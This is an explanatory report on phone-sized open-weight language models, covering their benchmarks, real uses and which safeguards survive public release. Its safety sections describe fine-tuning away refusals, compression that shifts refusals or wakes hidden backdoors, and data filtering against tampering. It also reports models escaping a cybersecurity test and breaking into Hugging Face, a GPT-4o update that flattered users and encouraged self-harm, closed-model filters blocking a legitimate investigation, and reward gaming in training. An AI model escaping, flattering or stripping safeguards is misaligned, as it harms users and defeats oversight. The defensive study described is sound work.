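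The phone models probably start to struggle with long inputs well before the advertised limit of 128,000 tokens, since they do badly at that length. In the MRCR test, developers hide eight similar passages in a long conversation and ask the model to reproduce a particular one. At 128,000 tokens, E2B averaged 19.1%, E4B 25.4% and Gemma 4 31B 66.4%. To save memory, many layers of the phone versions can use only the previous 512 tokens, so the remaining layers have to connect distant parts of the text. This design alone can't explain the gap, because the 31B version uses it too, with a window of 1,024 tokens.

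Gemma 4's training data covers at least 140 languages, but Google promises ready-to-use support for only about 35. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, E2B scored 67.4 and Gemma 4 31B scored 88.4. These averages can hide very poor results in individual languages. Larger models don't always follow instructions better across languages. On Multi-IF, which tests this over several turns of conversation, E2B scored 69.4 and Qwen3.5 9B only 62.6. The Liquid model scored highest, at 80.1, but one user reported that it switched to Japanese after a prompt mentioned "kaomojis", a Japanese style of emoticon.

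### How far phones trail the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the lag was 7 months on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, 6 months on a combined index, and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch's data ended in August 2025, and its end-of-year review kept the estimate of a year or less.

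The estimate doesn't cover phones, which have much less memory than the card, but Epoch's table of dated scores makes a rough calculation possible. Each lag below is the time between the release of the small model and that of the first frontier model in the table to score at least as high. The two older models would fit in a phone's memory if compressed to 4 bits, although their scores come from uncompressed versions.

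| Small model | Released | GPQA Diamond score and lag | MMLU-Pro score and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 61.0, 9 months | 74.0, 12 months |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 61.1, 11 months | 51.9, 17 months |
| Gemma 4 E4B | April 2026 | 58.6, 19 months | 69.4, 25 months |
| Gemma 4 E2B | April 2026 | 43.4, 25 months | 60.0, 25 months |

Phone-sized models therefore trail the frontier by roughly one to two years on these tests. The lag in everyday use is probably longer. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, and Hunyuan 4B's scores are consistent with this. It beat Gemma 4 E4B on GPQA Diamond but scored 17 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

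Much of the lag comes from the difference in size. Li discusses a trend called the Densing Law, according to which the capability that developers get from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that holds, a small model catches up with a given large one after:

*lag = log₂(large model's parameters ÷ small model's parameters) × 3.5 months*

For a model with a trillion parameters and a phone model with 8 billion, this formula gives a lag of about 24 months. For a 32-billion-parameter model on a graphics card, it gives 17 months, which is longer than Epoch measured, so the formula is only a rough guide. By the same formula, if frontier models grew tenfold while phone models stayed the same size, the lag would increase by nearly a year. Phone memory has almost stopped growing, so keeping the lag from lengthening depends on better training, distillation and compression.

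Even if phone-sized models stay two years behind the best models, the gap in ability widens when progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before.

Phone-sized models may never catch up with GPT-4 on factual knowledge. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 68.6% on Li's questions, while the trend line puts a typical 8-billion-parameter model at about 38%. Matching GPT-4 would take roughly 600 billion parameters, which would fill more than 80 GB even at the one-bit Bonsai's 1.125 bits per weight. Phones will match GPT-4 on facts only if developers find a much more efficient way to store facts in a model or the phone looks them up.

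### What people use these models for

Most current uses involve short inputs and results that a user can check at a glance. The Decoder reports that Gemini Nano, Google's closed phone model, runs on more than 140 million Android devices, where it suggests replies to messages and summarises audio. Bonggolto lists offline trip planning, recipe suggestions and control of smart home devices as uses on the Pixel 10.

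Google's examples for Android developers are similarly modest. In one, the model checks whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, and in another it works out when to send a reminder ten hours before an event. The model can also read charts and handwriting, although E2B makes more than twice as many errors as Gemma 4 31B when it extracts text from documents. The phone versions accept speech clips of up to 30 seconds.

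Some tasks need only a tiny model. Google's FunctionGemma has 270 million parameters and turns spoken or typed requests into commands for other apps, such as switching on the flashlight or adding a calendar entry. This takes little general knowledge, and the phone can reject a command that doesn't exist.

Apple lets other companies' apps use the model built into its phones. Particle.news's *Apple Brings On-Device AI to Third-Party Apps With Foundation Models* describes a fitness app that turns a written description of a workout into a structured routine, and a journal app that suggests things to write about. Apps can also give the model facts from their own data before it answers, so the answer doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

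### Sending harder tasks to a server

Phone makers can use a small model for easy requests and a larger one in a data centre for the rest. Apple (2025) described such a pair: a model with about 3 billion parameters on the phone and a larger mixture-of-experts model on its servers. The third generation of Apple's models has two that run on the device and three that run in the cloud, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*.

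The test scores suggest that a phone can rewrite a message or extract a date, while a server is better for obscure facts, very long documents and tasks with many steps. A developer can assign each feature to the phone or the server in advance. Deciding request by request is harder because the phone model has to detect questions it can't answer, and models often guess instead. In Li's tests, which included large models, they gave wrong answers to 37 to 47% of questions about founding years, although they could have answered "I don't know".

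Apple runs both the phone and server parts of its system. A developer who builds an app on an open-weight model has to find and pay for a server separately, and any request the app sends there is no longer private to the phone.

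## What users and researchers gain from open release

The table below lists five benefits of open phone models. The first three come from running the model on the phone, and the last two come from open weights. Gemini Nano runs on phones but its weights are not open, so it gives users only the first three.

| | Gemini Nano on a phone | Gemma 4 on a phone | An open model on a rented server |
|---|---|---|---|
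| Prompts can stay on the phone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Works without a network | Yes | Yes | No |
| No fee for use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Users can retrain the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users can keep a version for good | No | Yes | Yes |

### Privacy

When a company runs a model on its own servers, an employee can leak users' prompts, or a government can demand them. Gladstein (2026), who helps dissidents and journalists under authoritarian governments use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that this makes hosted models unsafe for them. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a more ordinary use of open-weight models, for privileged or classified material that must not leave the firm's or client's own systems.

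When a model runs on the phone, the AI company doesn't receive the user's messages, but the app still has access to them. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an Android assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care, built by HelpMum, a health organisation in Nigeria. Its model, Gemma 4 E2B, runs entirely offline, but when the phone reconnects, the app sends the stored conversations and usage records to an online service. A health organisation may have good reasons to want those records, but users would be wrong to assume that their conversations are private because the model runs offline.

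Anyone who can unlock a phone can also read the conversations stored on it. Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. The dissident in his main example uses a laptop, so his argument is a stronger case for larger open models than for phone models.

### Medical advice without a network

The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Many others have a connection they can't rely on or afford. *Structural Silence* (2026), a paper on speakers of under-served languages, reports that 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet, compared with 71.4% in cities, and that a tax on mobile data rose from 3% to 23% in eight years. A local model needs data only for the first download of a few gigabytes. It doesn't help people without a suitable phone, and in households that share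 one, only the person holding the phone can use the model.

The best evidence on offline use comes from two medical assistants. HelpMum compared Gemma 4 E2B with the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B in 45 simulated conversations. Gemma was far better at using details from earlier in a conversation, scoring 3.89 out of 4 to Qwen's 2.18. Clinicians then rated Gemma's answers to 150 separate questions, finding 147 acceptable and flagging one for a critical error. On a Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory, the app completed all nine test requests offline, typically in about 14 seconds each. On an emulated phone with 4 GB, the system shut Gemma down while it was loading.

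HelpMum's own doctors wrote the questions, and no patients took part. Some scores for agreement between reviewers were also close to zero, so the ratings are a poor guide to which answers were better.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that uses the larger Gemma 4 E4B. The app searches 87 clinical guideline documents stored on the phone and adds the three most relevant passages to the prompt. For 312 cases written by nurses in Kenya, an AI judge compared each answer with a doctor's list of key facts and looked for harmful advice.

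| Model and prompt | Key facts covered | Answers that avoided the question | Answers judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, plain prompt | 14% | 33% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, redesigned prompt | 28% | 3% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, plain prompt | 30% | 2% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, redesigned prompt | 35% | 1% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5 397B on a server, redesigned prompt | 42% | 0% | 0 |

With the plain prompt, Gemma 4 often just told the nurse to see a doctor. The redesigned prompt addresses the user as a clinician and asks for first-line treatment before any referral. Gemma 3n covered more of the key facts, but it made mistakes such as recommending a syphilis treatment at about a tenth of the correct dose, so Ren chose Gemma 4. A second AI model judged Gemma 4's one "dangerous" answer to be correct first aid for choking.

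That doesn't make the assistant safe. The AI judge rated another 16% of the assistant's answers potentially harmful, no clinician has checked the judge's ratings, and a planned field test did not take place.

HelpMum's smaller model did very well, while Ren's covered only 28% of the key facts. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. HelpMum's assistant gives general education, so advising someone to seek care is often a good answer. A nurse-midwife provides that care, so she needs to know the treatment itself.

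Neither project gained much from keeping reference material on the phone. Retrieved passages improved 11 of 74 HelpMum answers, made 4 worse and left 52 about the same. The other 7 scored lower for reasons the team couldn't trace to the passages. In Ren's tests, Gemma 4 covered 33% of the key facts without the guidelines and 28% with them, although the search usually found something relevant. In *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025) also found that the small models in an offline biology tutor struggled to use long passages, especially when some of the text was irrelevant. An app that carried a copy of Wikipedia would probably have the same problem.

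### Cost and response time

An app developer pays nothing when someone asks a local model a question, so a free app can serve any number of people. Users don't need a subscription or the credit card it usually requires. Gladstein says the need for a credit card excludes billions of people from closed models. Users do have to buy a phone with enough memory and charge it more often. The people who would benefit most from free offline advice are also the most likely to own a phone with 4 GB of memory, which was too little for HelpMum's assistant.

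Running locally also avoids the trip to a server and back. On a good connection that trip takes well under a second, whereas HelpMum's phone typically took 8.6 seconds to produce the first token of an answer. Running locally therefore speeds up responses mainly for people with fast phones, or for short commands.

### Adapting a model to a language

Tajik is a Persian language written in Cyrillic script, and there is little Tajik text online for models to learn from. Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues adapted two sizes of Gemma 3 to the language in *Soro* (2026). They continued training the models on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text, including the country's school textbooks, and then fine-tuned them on 40,000 examples written in the style of a teacher. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the continued training took about 38 hours on eight data-centre chips.

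Finally, they averaged the Tajik model's weights with those of Google's own chat version, in a ratio of 80 to 20. This restored some general ability and added 1.5 to 2 points to the Tajik scores. Averaging models this way requires access to both sets of weights.

The 12-billion-parameter model's average score on six sets of Tajik multiple-choice questions rose from 50.4% to 58.2%. When quantized to 4 bits, it kept most of the gain, scoring 56.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the improvement is useful but not dramatic. A pilot has reached 100 schools, where teachers report saving time preparing lessons. However, the model makes mistakes about local geography and recent changes to institutions, and the full user study has not yet taken place.

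Soro is good evidence for releasing open weights, but not for running models on phones. Most of the pilot schools use the 27-billion-parameter version, which runs on central servers, and some teachers find it too slow for live lessons. The 4-bit version of the smaller model takes 6.6 GB, slightly more than a phone app can use. The team is considering running this version on computers in rural schools.

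Retraining also left Gemma's token vocabulary unchanged. An average Tajik word takes 2.38 tokens and an average English word takes 1.78, so at the same number of tokens per second, a device produces about a quarter fewer words in Tajik than in English.

Governments also build on open-weight models. Ukraine's acting digital minister writes in the foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) that Ukraine chose Gemma as the basis for its national model.

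### Describing the world to blind users

People with low vision need to know where things are, but ordinary image descriptions are often too vague. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) retrained SmolVLM2, an open 500-million-parameter model that can process images, to mention distances, directions and hazards. They used Gemma 4 31B to write example descriptions of 9,646 videos, then trained SmolVLM2 to imitate them.

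The model's score for spatial detail, as judged by another AI model, rose from 3.21 to 3.83 out of 10, and its score for reading text in images rose from 32.5% to 65.5%. The finished model takes up 442 MB and runs offline on a mid-range Samsung Galaxy A55, but it takes 27 seconds to describe one image. That might be fast enough for describing a room or reading a sign, but it is far too slow to warn of an obstacle, because a person walking at a normal pace covers more than 30 metres in that time.

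Larger models can be difficult to run on current phones. *VisionAssist* (2026) describes a smartphone app for visually impaired people whose developers tried several larger models on a phone with 8 GB of memory. One worked once or twice and then repeatedly ran out of memory, and the team ended up sending images to Google's Gemini in the cloud.

*VisionAId* (Florea and Spînu, 2026) uses small specialised models on the phone to measure distances, recognise faces and identify banknotes, and an optional cloud model to describe the scene. The distance model takes about half a second on a Samsung Galaxy S21 Ultra. For tasks that need a fast answer, a narrow model on the phone currently works much better than a general one.

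### Keeping a model and changing supplier

People who download an open model can keep using the same file for as long as they have hardware that can run it, whereas a company can withdraw a hosted model, change it or restrict who uses it. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) cites a US government action in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya adds that a provider can downgrade a hosted model without notice, which is a problem for lawyers who have to show a court exactly how they produced a result.

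Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, its questions triggered the safety filters of closed models, so it used an open one. The case shows the value of having another supplier, although few people will do this kind of investigation on a phone.

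A stored copy of Gemma 4 does not change, so it would keep any serious flaw even if Google fixed that flaw in a later version.

### What researchers can do with the weights

A paid interface returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Researchers with the weights can also record the numbers that each layer computes, alter them and see how the answer changes. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its output, depends on this access. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own at Cornell University. He also works for Google DeepMind but wrote the essay as a Cornell professor.

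Small models make such work affordable. Choudhary and colleagues needed only a single graphics card for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Their scoring rules gave points for words such as "left" and "ahead", for distances and for warnings. The model got better at describing routes but worse at conveying the atmosphere of a scene, which the rules did not reward. Its score for atmosphere fell from 3.44 to 2.94. Because the researchers had the weights from before and after this stage, they could locate the damage and try to repair it with further training on 50 good descriptions.

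AI safety researchers worry about the same effect in far more capable models, where the neglected quality might be honesty. They can deliberately produce the effect in a small open model and test remedies at little cost.

Ren used open weights to check whether compression makes a medical model less safe. A hosted model's provider chooses its precision and needn't disclose it, but Ren could run the same Gemma 4 E4B at three precisions, without retrieval:

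| Precision | Key facts covered | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 32.8% | 16.4% |
| 8 bits | 33.1% | 15.7% |
| 16 bits | 32.0% | 15.4% |

The differences are small, so 4-bit compression did little or no harm on these questions. Most of the model's mistakes must have had another cause, most likely its small size, since Gemma versions with 26 to 33 billion parameters gave harmful answers only 6 to 9% of the time.

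Ren's AI judge was also an open model. Ren tested five candidate judges on 6,853 judgements that doctors had already made. The doctors found that answers met the required standard 77% of the time. OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b came within 4 points of that rate, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 was too strict, with a rate nearly 19 points lower than the doctors'. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and repeat the scoring, even if OpenAI stops offering it.

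Findings from small models don't always carry over to larger ones. When Ren's prompt also asked the models to follow the steps of a consultation, Gemma 3n gave 15 dangerous answers, up from 4 with the plain prompt. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen covered more key facts and gave no dangerous answers. A researcher who tested only Gemma 3n would have rejected a prompt that worked very well on the large model.

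Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a behaviour to particular documents. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists a few model families released with their training data, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM.

### Do open models prevent a concentration of power?

Elizabeth Seger, who works on AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*. If businesses, schools and governments come to depend on AI, the few companies that control access to it can raise prices, turn customers away and decide which subjects the models will discuss. Published weights give users an alternative that no company can withdraw.

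In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Konwinski (2026) argues that power is already becoming concentrated, with a handful of private companies deciding who can work with the most advanced models. An article from Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that only wider access to AI can reduce this risk.

The main objection is that people who use an open model still depend on whoever trains the next one. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases has 18 entries since 2023, from just eight organisations. All four from 2026 come from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Open-source software can grow from donated work, but Artzi points out that training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, concludes in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that open-source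 AI doesn't yet exist in the sense that open-source software does.

Seger's own institute, the Tony Blair Institute, accepts much of this. It expects a few American and Chinese firms to keep building the largest models, and calls openness "not a silver bullet for sovereignty". A country that adopts an open model may also come to rely on the chips and cloud services that the model's developer favours.

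Small models cost less to train, so more organisations can make them, but many still rely on large models to do so. Choudhary and colleagues needed Google's Gemma 4 31B to write their training descriptions. The Soro team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, to write its 40,000 teaching examples and to translate educational texts into Tajik. Google can't withdraw Soro from Tajikistan's schools, but it could make the next version much harder to build by restricting access to Gemini.

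Open weights limit companies' power over existing models much more than their power over future ones. How much this matters depends on how fast AI improves. If a two-year-old model is still good enough for most purposes, people can refuse bad terms and keep using what they have. If models become obsolete sooner, people will need new releases from the same few developers.

Konwinski wants to increase the number of developers by funding a shared research effort large enough to compete with the leading companies. The Tony Blair Institute considers building national models from scratch an inefficient use of public money because they soon fall behind. It recommends that governments pay for the data, tools and skills to adapt existing models instead. This would help a country make better use of the models large developers release, but the country would still depend on those developers continuing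 to release them.

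## Which safeguards survive once weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, users can keep a version with a dangerous fault indefinitely, and those able to retrain it can remove its safeguards. A company that hosts a model runs most of its protections on its own servers, so they don't come with the downloaded weights.

| Protection | Model on a company's servers | Open model offline on a stranger's phone |
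|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | The company applies them to every request | Work only if the app includes them and the phone's owner leaves them on |
| Usage monitoring | The company can search its logs for abuse | The developer receives no logs |
| Account bans | The company can shut a user out | The user needs no account |
| Updates | Reach everyone at once | Reach only people who download them |
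| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends downloads from the official page |
| Refusal training | In the weights, which users can't change | In the weights, which users can change |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Last until the company fills them | Last until anyone fills them, by training or by search |

### Filters, monitoring and recall

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that filters are worth releasing alongside a model, but that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable them. An app developer can put a filter around Gemma 4, but the phone's owner can load the same weights in an app without one.

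Monitoring catches abuse that isn't visible in any single request. A company might notice that one account has asked for ten thousand versions of the same email, even though each request looks harmless. When the model runs offline on a phone, the developer can't see these requests. Casper and colleagues add that this makes the harms of open models hard to study, because nobody has a central record of how people use them.

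In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Withdrawing a faulty open model from download can still slow its spread, and a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. These measures probably work fairly well for ordinary users, whose apps move on to newer models, but not for people who want the faulty version.

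Gemini Nano also runs on the phone, but it keeps more of these protections. Google still controls the model's filters and updates, so the company mainly gives up monitoring.

### Why refusal training is shallow

In refusal training, a developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The knowledge the model has already learned from an enormous body of text stays in the weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges the same limit in the company's own hosted models.

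*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier research that found refusal concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Safety training mostly changes how the reply starts. Because each token depends on the ones before it, an opening such as "I can't help with that" usually leads to a short, harmless answer.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, none above 8 billion parameters, and got all of them to comply with harmful requests while lowering each model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Five of the models had special defences against tampering. Models of this size fit on a phone when compressed to 4 bits.

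Users can download a model that somebody else has altered instead of altering one themselves. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that Hugging Face hosts about 7,000 such models, a rough figure based on a keyword search.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless material brought out harmful behaviour. A developer who retrains a model to name foods or to teach in Tajik should therefore test its refusals again, even if the new training text is harmless.

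Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the *TamperBench* researchers, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the security weaknesses found in open models may not be unique to them. But a company that hosts its model can watch for attacks and fix the model for all users.

### How compression changes refusals

Developers usually test the original model, while most people who run an open model on their phone use a compressed copy, often made by a third party. Compression can change how often a model refuses, even if nobody intends it to.

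*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the largest change in refusals that each format caused in any model, as judged by an AI.

| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 |
| 4-bit, llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 |
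| 3-bit, llama.cpp (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 |
| 2-bit, llama.cpp (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ are two other common ways of rounding weights to 4 bits. In seven of the 11 versions made with them, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points on Kadadekar's direct test while text quality held steady or improved, so checking only text quality would have missed the drop. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B, a model easily small enough for a phone.

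Kaya's study, from November 2026, shows that refusals can also increase. It covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which Kaya compressed to 4 bits with Apple's MLX software:

- Qwen 2.5 3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that had already begun. The share rose from 18% to 24% according to an AI judge. Kaya's own labels put the increase at 19 points, but with a margin of error that runs from 6 to 33.
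- Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer prompts designed to get around its safeguards, 35% instead of 45%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

To find out why, Kaya changed the weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding does, but in random patterns. The effects averaged nearly zero. When Kaya applied the real rounding errors at half their size, Llama's compliance still fell by about 6 points, although its ability to predict ordinary text had hardly changed. The effect on compliance therefore depends on which rounding errors a conversion produces, and it cannot be judged from the number of bits or a test of general ability.

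Both studies found little or no change with llama.cpp's common 4-bit format. Neither tested Google's LiteRT files or one-bit models such as Bonsai, and PrismML's published tests for Bonsai don't measure refusals. Kaya also cites a study of 2-bit files in which safety failures were concentrated in the smallest models, so very heavy compression is a greater concern on phones than elsewhere.

Compression can also trigger harmful behavior that someone deliberately built into a model. Kaya mentions research on models that behave well at full precision but badly once someone rounds their weights. Passing a safety test at full precision therefore doesn't guarantee that a compressed copy is safe, so people who share compressed models would need to test the exact file they share.

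### Filtering the training data

Refusal training fails because the knowledge remains in the weights. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested training-data filtering on a branch of biology that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They drew up a list of specialist terms from about 24,000 documents, and a program checked the training text against it. More than 90% of documents passed because they contained too few of the terms. The stricter of two filters removed all the rest, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. During the final stage, the milder one used a small language model to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Even with that extra check, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

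The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. At 4 bits, a model of this size takes about 3.5 GB, so the results apply directly to phone-sized models. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the biology that the filter removed, they did no better than chance when they had to answer without a list of options.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps (adjustments of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed within several hundred steps. Unrelated fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other defences in the comparison.

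O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such training run at about $50, if suitable text is available. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain, because the biology test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That would stop most people, but once one person with the necessary expertise succeeds, anyone can download the result.

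Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences rather than text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at everything else. Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. At the same price for computing, it would cost roughly $15 for their 650-million-parameter model.

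Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise another challenge to *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that in short training runs the filtered model's apparent resistance could largely disappear without any change in what it knew at release, so the missing knowledge may not have been the main cause of that resistance. If they are right, the 10,000-step figure overstates how much protection a developer gets from filtering.

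Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did badly without the summary but well when it was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could look up what it was never taught. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, stopped the models from using the summaries. No defence tested withstood both the summaries and further training on the subject.

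Answering from a supplied summary is much easier than finding the right paper. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and that nobody had directly tested whether this is also true of large models. Liquid AI's tests showed that current phone models are also weak at hard searches. Filtering therefore probably offers some protection against a phone model with search for now, but this will shrink as small models get better at searching.

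Filtering training data can remove specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the text. It is much less effective against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, because neither requires specialised knowledge. Filtering is also difficult for computer security, because the knowledge that helps someone attack a program is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. Success may also depend on details that developers rarely publish. According to Casper and colleagues, one attempt at filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

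### Training for tamper resistance

Developers can also train a model to resist later changes. In one common approach, they simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights to weaken it. But a model trained against one kind of attack often fails against another. Casper and colleagues found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, while independent testers usually break the defences within a few hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

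Most of these methods start with a finished model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead tried to limit unwanted knowledge during training. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps repaired most of the damage to its knowledge of other subjects.

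To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

| Defence | Medical text needed, tokens | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
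| Filtering out individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 times |

A twentyfold improvement is large, and the filtered model remained almost as good at general text as an unfiltered one, though it did somewhat worse on biology, the subject closest to medicine. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 1.5 million English words, or roughly twenty books, so the extra computing would hardly hinder an attacker.

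Filtering alone looks far weaker in *DETER* than in *Deep Ignorance*, where models resisted 300 million tokens. But *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer exam questions, while *DETER* tested how well it predicted medical text, which a model can get better at partly by picking up the vocabulary and style. The models in *DETER* were also much smaller. Neither number is therefore a reliable measure of how well filtering works in general.

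Suppression worked better in larger models. It made medical knowledge three times as hard to restore as filtering alone did at 113 million parameters, and 20 times as hard at 1 billion. Larger protein models were also harder to restore. If this pattern holds more widely, these defences will be weakest in the smallest phone models, although those models also contain the smallest amount of dangerous knowledge.

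### Modular training

Filtering removes dangerous knowledge for every user, including hospitals and security teams with a good reason to use it. A developer who wanted versions with and without virology would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes a way to get both from one training run.

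The method adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology modules to make predictions. The virology modules learn from every batch of this text, but the general weights learn from only some batches, about half in the main experiment. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the modules. A developer could keep the complete model for vetted users and delete the virology modules from the version it publishes. Switching the modules off would not be enough, because anyone with the file could switch them on again.

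The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. One training run could produce 16 versions of the model, because each subject's modules could be kept or deleted. Deleting them worked about as well as filtering the subject's text out from the start, and the model's general ability stayed close to normal. When the team then trained the reduced model on half a million tokens of the missing subject, it recovered about as little as a filtered model did. The same training mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after a model has been trained.

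Modular training did better than filtering when labels were missing. A developer can't correctly label every document in a huge collection, and a filter misses dangerous documents that have no label. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels, then tested each model on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Once a module has begun to specialise in a subject, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

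Still, 60% is far from zero. General language skill helps a model predict text on any subject, so a model without its virology modules still does fairly well on virology papers. Roland and colleagues also found that removal worked relatively better in larger models, up to the largest they tested (5 billion parameters), but they say that in absolute terms these models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost.

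The attack in these tests was also small, using half a million tokens, about one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a determined attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a real task. They also didn't test how modular training interacts with instruction tuning, which a phone assistant needs. Like filtering, the method can't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it.

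Anthropic says it has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. But in a July 2026 statement, it named the method as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The method is promising for phone models, but it needs to be tested in working assistants and against much stronger attacks.

### Guard models on the phone

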